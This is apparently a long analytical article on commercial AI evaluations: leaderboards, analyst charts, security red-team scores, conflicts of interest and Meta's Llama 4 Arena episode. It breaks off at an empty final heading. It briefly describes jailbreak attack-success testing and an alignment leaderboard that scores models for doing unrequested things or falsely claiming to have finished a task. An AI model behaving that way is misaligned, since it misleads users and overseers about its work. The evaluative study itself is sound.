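# Commercial evaluations of AI models and their influence on procurement and policy

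## What commercial evaluations are and who produces them

A commercial evaluation is a published assessment of AI models by a company that earns money from evaluating, advising on, securing or investing in AI. It may be a public table that ranks chatbots by users' votes, an analyst's chart of suppliers, a security company's count of how often attacks on a model succeeded, or a venture capital firm's survey of which models businesses pay for. Companies consult these assessments when choosing a supplier, and journalists and legislators cite them. Most are published without peer review.

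### Testing and buying

The models evaluated are mostly large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. An evaluation is any systematic assessment of how such a model behaves. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses "benchmark" for a narrower kind of evaluation, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that a model's result can be compared with other models' results or with last year's. Whoever runs the benchmark scores each model's answers and averages the scores. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by these averages or by users' votes.

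Because a score is an average over a limited number of tasks, it has sampling error. Vals AI, a company that sells benchmarking, publishes a standard error beside its scores. For a benchmark it runs once, this is the standard deviation of the marks divided by the square root of the number of tasks. On a hundred right-or-wrong questions, a model that gets 70 right has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so a two-point lead over a rival means very little. Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality its makers claim to measure, is harder to assess than sampling error, and even a precise test can have little of it.

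In red-teaming, testers play the attacker and try to make a model produce output that its developer prohibits, such as working malware. They may try single messages or build up to the request over a whole conversation. A red-team report is a published account of these attempts, and its headline number is usually the attack success rate, the share of attempts that worked. For example, a jailbreak score of 18% on Enkrypt AI's *LLM Safety Leaderboard* means that 18% of the attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions succeeded.

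Procurement is how an organisation decides what to buy and from whom. Staff write down requirements, draw up a shortlist, compare the candidates and negotiate a contract. Published evaluations appeal to buyers because they save the work of testing. Reuel and colleagues note that buyers commonly rely on reported results, partly because doing so requires no computation of their own. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's capability as what economists call a credence good, meaning that the customer cannot assess it directly and uses the score as a proxy.

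### Grey literature

Librarians use the term "grey literature" for documents that circulate outside normal publishing channels. Schöpfel (2011), in *Towards a Prague Definition of Grey Literature*, traced how they have defined it. The standard definition, which a conference in Luxembourg approved in 1997, covers documents that government, academia, business and industry produce, in print or electronic form, and that commercial publishers do not control. A 2004 conference in New York added that publishing must not be the producer's primary activity. Schöpfel's Prague definition keeps all this and adds, among other things, that the document must be good enough for a library or repository to collect and preserve.

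AI evaluations fit these definitions poorly. A Cisco blog post meets the New York condition because Cisco's main business is selling network equipment and security, not publishing. Gartner's reports fit it less clearly, because written research for subscribers is a large part of what Gartner sells. Chillag, a librarian cited in Schöpfel's review, held that reports become "white" once someone collects and sells them. By that standard, Gartner's free summaries would be grey and its full reports white. Libraries also seem unlikely to preserve a leaderboard that changes every week.

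For AI, it is more useful to define grey literature loosely, as the reports, blog posts, rankings and white papers that organisations issue outside peer-reviewed publishing, whether or not they charge for them. The label does not indicate quality. The specialists Schöpfel reviewed disagreed about how far to trust grey documents, with some considering them suspect and others considering a prestigious issuer's name a sufficient guarantee. The category is also much wider than commercial evaluation and includes, for example, test reports from government laboratories.

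### Five kinds of producer

Analyst firms advise organisations on which technology to buy. Gartner, the best known, publishes the *Innovation Guide for Generative AI Model Providers* (2025), which includes "Emerging Market Quadrants". These are a form of analyst quadrant, a chart that plots suppliers by their scores on two axes. Only a one-paragraph summary of the guide is public. Clients get the full research, along with conversations with analysts, access to networks of executives and an AI tool for querying Gartner's research. In its copyright notice, Gartner asserts that its publications are opinions that should not be taken as statements of fact, and that no third party influences them.

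Arena, formerly LMArena, runs a leaderboard based on public votes. Visitors see answers from two anonymous models side by side and vote for the better one, and the company publishes the resulting ranking for free. It sells a service called AI Evaluations, announced in September 2025 for "enterprises, model labs, and developers", which offers detailed analyses of the community's feedback, samples of the underlying data and committed delivery times. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the service was earning money at a rate of $100 million a year. Some of the companies that Arena ranks are therefore also its customers. At the service's launch, the company promised to score every publicly released model by the same method regardless of commercial interest.

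Benchmark companies run the tests themselves. Artificial Analysis has measured more than 500 models, and its Intelligence Index has become a shorthand for how good a new model is. When the software developer and blogger Willison wrote up a small Chinese model in August 2026, he led with its score of 52. The company charges $417 a month per seat for data and reports, according to its price page, *Access the world's leading insights on AI*. Larger clients can buy workshops, strategy advice and custom tests. The company also invites "model labs looking for private benchmarking and launch support" to get in touch, at the foot of its page for businesses.

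Vals AI, the other prominent benchmark company, builds its tests from professional work in law, finance, medicine and software. It divides most of its material into three sets: an open set that shows outsiders what the tasks look like, a private set that it licenses to companies for their own checks, and a secret set that it uses for its published scores. Vals AI's *About Vals* explains that public tests soon end up in developers' training data, which spoils the results. Vals also sells the software for running evaluations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all cited its results in the documents they publish with new models, according to Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation*, and the company says it has supported the US Department of Commerce and members of Congress. *Investing in Vals* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), written for the venture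 capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, one of its investors, compares Vals to credit-rating agencies, auditors and the product-safety certifier UL.

Secret tests are a sensible but perhaps incomplete defence. Dave and colleagues simulated a market of developers, buyers, funders and regulators, and switched its benchmarks from published to hidden tasks and weightings. The gap between a model's score and its users' satisfaction shrank on most benchmarks but widened on a few. They appropriately present this simulated result as a hypothesis for others to test.

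Security companies publish the results of attacks on AI models. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley, all of Cisco, introduced the company's LLM Security Leaderboard, whose scores give equal weight to single messages and longer conversations. Cisco tests the models without guardrails, the extra filters that a business would often put around them. It also sells guardrails through its product AI Defense, which Cisco says attacks a customer's models automatically, generates guardrails for the weaknesses it finds and inspects traffic once the application is running. In May 2026, Cisco's researchers reported on how models hold up in long conversations and concluded that "the security perimeter has to move outside the model", as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026). They may well be right, but Cisco has a commercial interest in that conclusion because AI Defense operates outside the model.

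Enkrypt AI is a smaller company in the same business. Its leaderboard averages four risks (jailbreaks, bias, malware and toxicity). At the launch, Global Security Mag's *Enkrypt AI Unveils LLM Safety Leaderboard* presented it as a new part of a commercial suite that includes red-teaming and guardrails. Enkrypt AI's website lists the model developer AI21 Labs both among the subjects of its research reports and among its customer success stories. In a blog post, Enkrypt AI fairly criticised a competing leaderboard for leaving out confidence intervals, without which small differences in rank might be noise, and recommended its own leaderboard.

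Unlike the other producers of evaluations, investors don't test models. The latest survey report from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, *2026* (2026), put business spending on deploying AI at $177 billion a year. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, reported for a Chinese business daily that Menlo polled nearly 400 US decision-makers and estimated that Anthropic takes 55% of business spending on language model APIs, up from 40% a year earlier. Menlo owns part of the company it ranks first. Gülen (2025), in *Anthropic leads enterprise LLMs with 32% market share*, calls it a major Anthropic investor, and a banner above the 2026 report congratulated Anthropic on its stock-market listing "from your partners". Menlo publishes the surveys for free and makes its money from its investments. Buyers may choose a model for its price or out of habit, so market share doesn't necessarily reflect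 quality, but Menlo's partners do connect the two. Tully, Das and colleagues (2025), in *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, described spending as consolidating around "high-performing" models when they named Anthropic the new market leader.

### Other evaluators, and the hard cases

Commercial evaluators are one of several groups that test AI models. Developers test their own models and publish the results in a system card or model card, a document that accompanies a release. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test models with public funding. Non-profit groups such as METR test them for dangerous capabilities, sometimes in cooperation with the developer. University researchers build benchmarks and publish them as papers. A well-known example is Stanford's HELM, which scores models on many measures.

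Most cases can be classified by asking separately whether the work was peer reviewed and how its producer makes money. Suppose a security company posts a paper on a preprint server such as arXiv. The paper has the abstract, references and method section of a scholarly article, but it is grey literature because nobody outside the company has reviewed it. It is also a commercial evaluation because the company sells security. If a conference later accepts the paper, it stops being grey literature but remains a commercial evaluation, because the company still makes its money from security.

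Arena moved in the other direction, from research project to company. It began in 2023 at the University of California, Berkeley. When Arena, then called LMArena, announced that it was growing beyond a research project, it admitted that it had not "fully worked out the business model", but it already expected AI companies to want neutral evaluation services. Its leaderboard's status as a commercial evaluation is best dated from September 2025, when it began selling those services, though one could argue for the date it first took investors' money. Throughout, visitors continued to compare two anonymous answers and vote. The university retains a link to Arena through its investment arm, which co-led a funding round in January 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) reported.

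Academic work can also have commercial ties. The study by Reuel and colleagues passed peer review at a leading machine-learning conference, and one of its lead authors works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and has released some. Hugging Face is among the organizations the study grades, and its reporting scored 0.43 out of 3, which is poor. The authors disclosed that some of them had worked on models or evaluations in the sample, and they applied the same procedure to every item.

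### How much evaluation outsiders do

That study also gives the fullest count of who evaluates what, though it covers only seven kinds of social impact: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the labour of data workers and content moderators. Between July and October 2025, Reuel and colleagues gathered 186 reports that developers had issued with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release. Of the 248, 211 were wholly third-party, meaning the evaluator had not built the model. Another 17 came wholly from developers, and in the remaining 20 a developer reported on both its own model and other companies' models.

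The study then graded every source for detail, from 0 for no mention to 3 for a report full enough to understand and put in context. Developers' reports on their own models averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this gap comes from the method, because a developer's report scores zero on every topic it skips, whereas the study found third-party papers by searching for those topics. The grades also measure how much an evaluator disclosed, and a fully described test can still be a bad one. Still, developers' low scores are consistent with their interviews, in which one said that companies often run such evaluations only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics "or if regulation forces us".

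Third parties report little on topics that depend on developers' internal information. Only 8% of developers' release reports mentioned data and moderation labour, and third parties had almost nothing to add because they cannot see whom a developer employs or on what terms. They also lack the information to assess energy use and training costs. Third parties favour well-known models, examining mostly American ones, then Chinese ones, and few from elsewhere.

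The 211 sources show little about how much *commercial* evaluation exists, because Reuel and colleagues kept only peer-reviewed papers in their third-party search, which excluded vendors' blog posts and white papers as well as analysts' reports. They added leaderboards separately. "Third-party" means only that the evaluator did not build the model, so the term covers a professor's benchmark, Cisco's leaderboard, and the part of a developer's report that grades its competitors.

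A third-party evaluator is not necessarily independent. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI both call themselves independent, and neither builds models. 8VC's *Announcing Our Investment in Vals* attributes the value of Vals' numbers partly to their coming from "a party with no model to sell". *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which evaluators must be able to choose their methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and the access. They must also be able to run the tests, repeat them and continue testing over time.

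Public bodies can also lack full independence. In a 2025 exercise in which several governments' AI safety institutes tested AI agents together, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no documentation of Kenya running a model. Across this exercise, two similar ones and twelve African evaluation projects, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the infrastructure were at most partially independent.

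## Three views of their worth

People who write about commercial evaluations disagree about whether the companies behind them deserve trust, and about whether anyone important acts on the results. The evaluators say they do work that public bodies and journals can't, and that a reputation for bias would ruin them. Scholars of auditing reply that good intentions do little to prevent bias when an evaluator depends on the companies it ranks, or sells fixes for the faults it reports. Both sides may overrate the issue if serious buyers run their own tests and politicians cite whatever supports a decision they have already made.

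### The case for trusting the market

Arena's founders say that a university could not have kept the leaderboard going. They published their research paper on it in March 2024, and many of the students involved then went back to their own projects, but the public kept using the site. *In The Arena*, a profile by Quinn that one of Arena's investors published, quotes the chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, as saying that the project would have been "resource-starved" without a company. He recalls thinking that the forum likely would not survive unless they formed one.

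He has a point, because universities reward the paper and give much less credit for keeping a website running and adding each new model to it. The site is also expensive. According to Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, the notes to a podcast interview with Angelopoulos, most of the $100 million that Arena raised in 2025 was to cover the computing cost of letting visitors use the models for free. Those visitors hold tens of millions of conversations a month.

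Arena is also faster than peer review, which usually takes months. By the time a paper is published, developers have often replaced the models in it, whereas Arena's visitors sometimes try a model before its release. "AI evaluation has often lagged behind model development," the co-founder Ion Stoica said in LMArena's announcement of that first funding. In October 2026 the company raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, and it now claims a larger role. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reported Arena's reasoning that AI is improving faster than people can evaluate it, that fixed benchmarks stop working once a model recognises the test, and that the world needs a neutral third party to check that AI is safe in real use. Arena has added a leaderboard for alignment, which one might have expected a government institute to do. It scores whether models do things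 that users didn't ask for, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task.

Critics of the industry agree that public bodies have fallen short. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) judged in *Outsider Oversight* that US regulators lacked the capacity to audit algorithms themselves. They also pointed out that the National Institute of Standards and Technology tested facial recognition for years without measuring how error rates differed between demographic groups, until an outside audit called Gender Shades exposed the problem. Gender Shades was not a commercial product, however, so the example shows the value of outsiders in general but is little evidence about companies.

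Evaluators that take money from the firms they rank argue that they can be trusted because they would go out of business if people stopped believing them. When LMArena's founders announced the company in April 2025, they wrote that neutrality and the community's trust would always be "essential to the success of our business". They had not yet secured any financial backing, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Gartner makes the same argument in response to some people in the technology industry who suspect that a good position in a Magic Quadrant, its best-known chart, costs money. In *What does it cost to be included in Gartner research?*, DiPerna (2019), a senior specialist in the company's ombuds office, answered "nothing" and wrote that allowing suppliers to buy positions "would destroy the foundation that our business is based on".

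This argument is stronger for Gartner than for Arena. Gartner's *Independence and Objectivity* reports that "the vast majority of our revenue comes from end users of technology", so most of the people a crooked ranking would mislead could cancel their subscriptions. Arena's readers pay nothing. They can punish the company only by leaving, which would deprive it of the votes its paid analyses depend on. But a bad ranking might not drive them away. Peter Deng, a partner at the investor Felicis, told Quinn that consumers come for free access to the newest models and the chance to evaluate them directly. Neither attraction depends on the published ranking being right.

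Both companies also have rules to keep paid work from influencing the rankings. Gartner forbids its analysts to own stock in the sectors they cover. Suppliers can buy advice on strategy and market trends, but Gartner (2025) bars analysts from using those sessions to discuss forthcoming research or explain how suppliers can improve their positions. Kart (2023), who leads the ombuds office, adds that suppliers can't opt out of a report if analysts decide to include them, and that all suppliers get the same chance to brief the analysts and review the text before publication. Her office sits in Gartner's legal and compliance department, apart from research and sales.

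Under Arena's simpler rule, models "can't pay to get on, can't pay to get off", as Latent Space puts it. Angelopoulos also stresses that Arena publishes its method, so anyone can see how it calculates the ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by researchers at the AI developer Cohere and elsewhere, criticizes Arena's private testing, but the company rejects that criticism.

Nearly all of this is the companies' own account of themselves. *The Gartner Tax and Magic Quadrants* (Rich, 2013) is somewhat more independent, since Rich had left Gartner more than six years earlier. He insisted that "vendors cannot directly buy MQ ratings" and that analysts' pay doesn't depend on what suppliers spend, but allowed that money can influence the process in other ways.

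Defenders can fairly point out that without commercial evaluators, most buyers would have only the developers' own reports, which Reuel and colleagues found thin on social impacts, and whatever academics had tested. A flawed score from a company that didn't build the model may well be better than no outside score. There is also demand for commercial evaluation. When Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invested in Arena, it wrote that government agencies were "already engaging" and that regulated industries were trying private versions of the service.

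### The case for outside rules

Raji and colleagues credit outside academics, journalists, regulators and law firms with some of the most striking discoveries of algorithmic bias, but they worry about outsiders whom the company under scrutiny has chosen or hired. They draw on research into audits of companies' environmental and social records, where they see a clear precedent for "auditors compromised by selection, payment, or employment by auditees".

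In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write about licensed bodies that would check AI systems against fixed requirements. They warn that an interest in the outcome can influence what experts notice, which evidence they pursue and how they present it, even if they don't consciously intend it. Forensic science had to develop safeguards for this reason.

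Andreessen Horowitz praised Vals AI by comparing it to a credit-rating agency, but Kalkar and colleagues cite those agencies as a warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. A bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could try another, so every agency had a reason to be generous. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings. When the housing market collapsed, the securities plunged in value and the agencies sharply downgraded them.

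The best reply to Arena and Gartner seems to be that the rating agencies also had reputations to protect. Fear of losing trust disciplines an evaluator only if its readers can discover a bad rating in time to act, and investors discovered the bad ratings too late. Buyers of AI may struggle too, because they can't assess a model's capability directly.

The comparison with banks is imperfect. Banks sought ratings to sell securities, whereas developers can sell a model without an Arena ranking. If Arena keeps its promise to score every public release, a developer also can't avoid a low rank by going to another evaluator, though it can still advertise whichever ranking is most favorable.

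Evaluators that also sell fixes have a different conflict of interest. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars financial auditors from providing certain other services that might compromise their audits. By the same logic, Kalkar and colleagues conclude that verification organisations should not sell remediation or advice to the companies they evaluate. Taken literally, this rule wouldn't cover a company like Cisco, which grades developers' models and sells guardrails to the businesses that use them. The reasoning still applies, because a company that sells protection benefits from alarming results, whereas an evaluator that depends on developers' fees has a reason to be lenient.

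Developers can also influence an evaluation without paying for it, by deciding how much the evaluator sees, how long it has and what it may publish. Raji and colleagues cite the consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue, a maker of hiring software, as a case where a company's control over publication distorted how the results were reported. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding independent evaluators in their companies with privileges like an employee's. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing the findings already threaten those evaluators' independence. This objection is strongest where testers need inside access. Cisco, for example, doesn't need a developer's cooperation to attack a model that anyone can download.

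These scholars think independence has to come from rules that neither party can waive. Raji and colleagues compared established audit systems, including those for financial statements, nursing homes and children's toys. They looked at who chooses the target and scope, how free the auditors are from conflicted parties, what access and legal protection auditors have, what standards they must meet, and what has to happen after the audit. Nearly all the systems had specific standards, and all had some way of obtaining confidential information. AI auditing in 2022 had no reliable equivalent. Kalkar and colleagues would make companies pay for verification without letting them choose the evaluator.

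Neither paper is mainly about leaderboards or analyst quadrants, but their arguments extend naturally to both. Dave and colleagues make this extension when they cite Raji's group and a 2022 paper by Costanza-Chock and colleagues to support the point that evaluators may face conflicts of interest when they take money from, or sell services to, the developers they evaluate.

A more serious problem is that most of the proposed institutions don't exist. Kalkar and colleagues admit that nobody has established criteria for certifying AI evaluators or an institution to apply them. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets evaluators earn an official designation, but it doesn't require developers to use a designated evaluator. A company choosing a model this month has to rely on something else. Kalkar and colleagues may also have an interest of their own, since all four belong to the Independent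 AI Evaluation Foundation and their proposals would give independent evaluators more work.

### The case that their influence is overstated

The easiest way to make the case for this view is to draw on arguments that people have made for other purposes. The case begins with the difference between scoring well on a general test and doing a particular job well. The BCG Henderson Institute, the research arm of the consultancy Boston Consulting Group, argues that the usual tests of abstract mathematics and graduate-level reasoning "rarely reflect real business needs". It makes an exception for some coding benchmarks, which it considers useful to companies that want a model for coding. Kalkar and colleagues similarly argue that a finding about a model in one setting should not transfer automatically to another. The same model, they say, may need independent checking when it screens job applicants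 but not when it drafts emails.

When a company can't learn what it needs from published scores, it makes sense to test the models on its own work. The BCG Henderson Institute urges executives to do this with realistic data, in the setting where they will use the model. Procurement specialists have been similarly sceptical of analysts' charts. The procurement blog Strategic Sourceror (2018) ran a four-part series on why companies shouldn't focus on a Magic Quadrant when choosing technology.

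Experience may also correct a bad first choice. In Dave and colleagues' simulation of the market, each group of customers weighs published scores against its own experience, a design based on another team's interviews with practitioners. The scores influence which supplier a group adopts, and the model's true capabilities determine how satisfied the group is afterwards. The group then decides whether to switch based on its satisfaction, the cost and any safety incidents. These are assumptions, not findings about real buyers, but they are reasonable.

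Similarly, an official who already wants to restrict a company will look for supporting evidence and probably find some. If a congressional committee already regarded the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a threat, a security company's test of DeepSeek's model added a citation to the committee's report but did not change its conclusion. Companies can also use evaluations to support positions they already hold. Raji and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" by a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim did not address the legal challenges over how Clearview had obtained its images of faces.

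If all this is right, the dispute over conflicts of interest matters much less. A biased score does little harm when nobody acts on it, so there is less reason to build a system of licences and fees to prevent bias.

The weakest part of the case is the step from what buyers should do to what they actually do. The BCG Henderson Institute warns that choosing a model by leaderboards alone "can lead to costly mistakes", which suggests that some buyers do choose that way, though its parent company sells advice to the executives it is addressing. Even a buyer that runs careful tests has to decide which models to include. A company with time to try four will probably draw up a shortlist from something it has read, and may never try a low-ranked model that would have done well. Switching later can be expensive, so a buyer may keep its first choice even if it is disappointed.

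Rankings can also influence what developers do, whatever buyers think of them. The BCG Henderson Institute itself complains that leaderboards push developers toward marginal improvements in areas that don't help businesses. Arena's supporters claim a much larger effect. In its notes, Latent Space credits the appearance of Google's image model Nano Banana on the site with changing Google's market share "overnight" and moving billions of dollars in stock. An evaluator has reason to exaggerate its importance, but if the claim is even partly true, Arena's influence is considerable.

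A citation can do harm even if it came after the decision. A committee chairman who made up his mind before reading a security company's report may still use it to persuade undecided colleagues.

### Where the views part

These positions are partly compatible. Someone could believe that Gartner's analysts are honest, that security companies have bad incentives, and that few large buyers take much notice of either. Most of the remaining disagreement is about five factual questions.

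1. Do the scores measure what readers take them to measure? Arena's defence assumes that visitors' votes track something buyers want, and the BCG Henderson Institute doubts that most public leaderboards do. The answer may well differ between votes, attack tests and analysts' charts.

2. Does payment change the results? Gartner and Arena say that it never does. If Kalkar and colleagues are right about incentives, paying customers should tend to do better than equally good companies that don't pay. By the same reasoning, evaluators that sell protection should report worse results than evaluators that don't, when both test the same models.

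3. How many decisions would have gone differently without the evaluation? Counting citations can't settle this, because a buyer can use a ranking without citing it and a legislator can cite a test without having been swayed by it.

4. Do these evaluations leave buyers, journalists and officials believing that models are safer than they are? Leniency toward paying developers would have that effect, and alarm from companies that sell guardrails would have the opposite one. Both could happen at once, to different models.

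5. Would outside rules improve matters? If conflicts of interest distort the results badly, then disclosing them, or separating payment from the choice of evaluator, should make the results more reliable. If the distortion is small, the same rules would mostly add cost and delay to evaluations whose main advantage is speed.

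## What crowd-voted leaderboards measure

Arena asks visitors which of two answers they prefer. The calculation that turns their votes into a ranking is standard and mostly sound. The harder problems are that developers can choose which version of a model gets a published score, and that people may prefer an answer for reasons that don't matter to a buyer.

### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Arena writes the prompt and learns the two models' names only after voting. Arena discards some votes before calculating its rankings. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2025 Arena was dropping about 10% of votes because too many people had submitted the same prompt, and less than 4% because the visitor had tried to make a model reveal its identity. In September 2025 it began removing votes from people who seemed to be choosing arbitrarily.

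Simply counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also suits sports and games. It gives each AI model a rating, R, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

The 400 comes from the Elo system for rating chess players. If model A leads model B by 20 points, the power of ten is 10^(−20/400), or about 0.89, and A's chance of winning a vote is 1/(1 + 0.89), or 53%, so B still wins about 47 of every 100 votes. A 100-point lead gives A a 64% chance, and a 400-point lead gives it 91%.

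Arena calculates the set of ratings that makes the observed votes most probable. If A and B were the only models and A won 640 votes out of 1,000, the best fit would put A 100 points ahead. With hundreds of models, shared opponents link the ratings. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula gives A a 76% chance of beating C, even if voters have never compared the two directly.

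Every rating has a margin of error, and since November 2025 Arena has published a "rank spread" beside each model's rank. The best rank in the spread is one plus the number of models whose margins lie entirely above the model's own. A model in sixth place could therefore be first if its margin overlaps those of all five models above it, and quoting only its rank leaves out that uncertainty.

### The Llama 4 episode

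In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta's announcement, as Willison quotes it, advertised an LMArena score of 1417, which was high enough for second place. It attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which was not the version Meta had released.

Testers soon noticed that Maverick performed differently elsewhere. LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In these battles, the model gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

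Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, blamed the uneven quality on services that had not finished setting the model up, and he denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained on test questions. But when Yann LeCun left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder.

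Maverick was a respectable model. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index, and its page *Llama 4 Maverick* places the model 15th of the 101 tracked at the time. Arena ranks a different set of models, so Maverick's 32nd place there may not conflict with Epoch AI's ranking, but neither is close to second. A company that chose Maverick for its second place on Arena would have received a different product from the one that earned that rank.

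### Private testing

Meta had used private testing on Arena beforehand. In private testing, a developer enters unreleased versions under code names, sees how they score, and chooses which to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which Singh and colleagues posted later that month, counted 27 unreleased Meta models on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that read images. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS later accepted the paper.

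Singh and several co-authors worked at Cohere. The others came from Princeton, Stanford, MIT, the University of Waterloo, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Cohere and the Allen Institute both have models on Arena, so they had a competitive interest in the findings. The team also had unusual access to data through Cohere, because Arena shares some data with developers about their own models.

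"The Leaderboard Illusion" draws on about two million battles covering 243 models from 42 developers. Arena leaves private tests out of the data it releases, so between January and March 2025 the researchers also used a script to ask anonymous models on the site who they were. Asking this disqualifies the vote, so the script didn't affect the rankings. The researchers identified 64 private models from ten developers in 5,864 of these battles. Google had ten private models on the main leaderboard, and no university laboratory had any. The method depends on models naming their makers correctly. The three months also included Meta's preparations for a big launch, so the count probably makes Meta look more unusual than it was.

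Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the model versions are identical. Suppose a developer enters ten copies of one model with a true rating of 1300, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the developer can expect to publish a score of about 1315. With two copies, the expected inflation is about 6 points, and with fifty it is about 22.

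An error of 10 points is realistic. In March 2025 the team entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, and Arena scored them 1069 and 1052, each with a margin of roughly 20 points either way. Four other models scored between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the margins overlap, so the two scores don't conflict. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism that a developer allowed to pick the higher score can turn ordinary noise into a better rank.

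The size of the effect is less certain. The paper inconsistently puts the gain at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena replied that the larger figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread between variants, and estimated the real bias at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That estimate looks about right if only luck separates the variants' scores. With 3,000 votes against equal opponents, the random error is about 6 points, which would make the best of 50 identical copies look roughly 14 points too good. This excess shrinks as people keep voting, and about half of it disappears once a model has collected as many votes after its release as it had before.

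Bigger gains require versions that really differ. The team entered two candidate versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. LMArena considers this a benefit of private testing because it helps developers find their best model, which here means the version that Arena's visitors like most. Even accepting that, one could still object that a developer with twenty attempts can overtake a rival that has a better range of models but only one attempt.

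LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could enter as many variants as the system had room for, and that it had published its testing policy in March 2024. It also said that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because Singh and colleagues had submitted at least four private variants as experiments for the paper, and Cohere had never tested privately before. LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants, which suggests that the old policy had not made this clear.

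### Who gets the battles and the data

Arena does not show all models equally often. Singh and colleagues found that a single Google or OpenAI model took part in as many as 34% of a day's battles, whereas no model from the smaller developer Reka exceeded 3.3%. LMArena said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. That is sensible for a free chat service but poor for measurement, because the models with the least certain scores need the most votes.

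Battles also give developers data, because a developer that serves its own model sees every prompt Arena sends to it. The paper estimates that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. LMArena objected that the paper's 8.8% figure for open-source models left out open-weight models such as Llama, and said the correct share for open models was 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about labels, because the paper counts open-source and open-weight models separately.

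To test the effect of training on Arena data, the team trained three copies of a small Cohere model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. An OpenAI model then compared each copy's answers with a Llama model's on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's visitors. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons. They scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, so the Arena data made the judge more likely to prefer their answers but did not add to their general knowledge.

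The paper's most quoted number, a relative gain of 112%, refers to the improvement from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that nobody had measured this gain on Arena itself, with human voters. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that developers with more Arena data can do better on Arena. Visitors also repeat prompts, and 7.3% of those that Cohere's models received from Arena in December 2024 recurred word for word in January.

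The last complaint was about retired models. Arena listed 47 models as retired, but the team found 205 more that Arena had almost stopped showing without an announcement. This can distort the ratings of the models that remain, because the Bradley–Terry model assumes that old and new battles test the same thing. In one simulation, four models first competed mostly on one kind of task and then mostly on another. Removing one of them halfway through changed the order of the other three, because its old results still counted and it could not get new ones.

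### What Arena changed

LMArena promised to state its rules on multiple variants and mark retired models clearly. It also promised to label a model's score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in after release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. In September 2025 it introduced a "preliminary" tag, which it described as applying more broadly, to any model tested anonymously before its public release. By then it had also begun giving less weight to battles between models that appear often, which partly corrects for uneven exposure. It released its ranking code in December and the full history of its leaderboards in April 2026.

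Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to cap the number of private variants, disclose how many each developer had tested, and keep every variant's score public. In its reply, LMArena offered none of these and defended its practice of publishing results only for models the public can use. A reader can therefore see that a score is preliminary, but not whether it was the best of two variants or forty.

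### What voters reward

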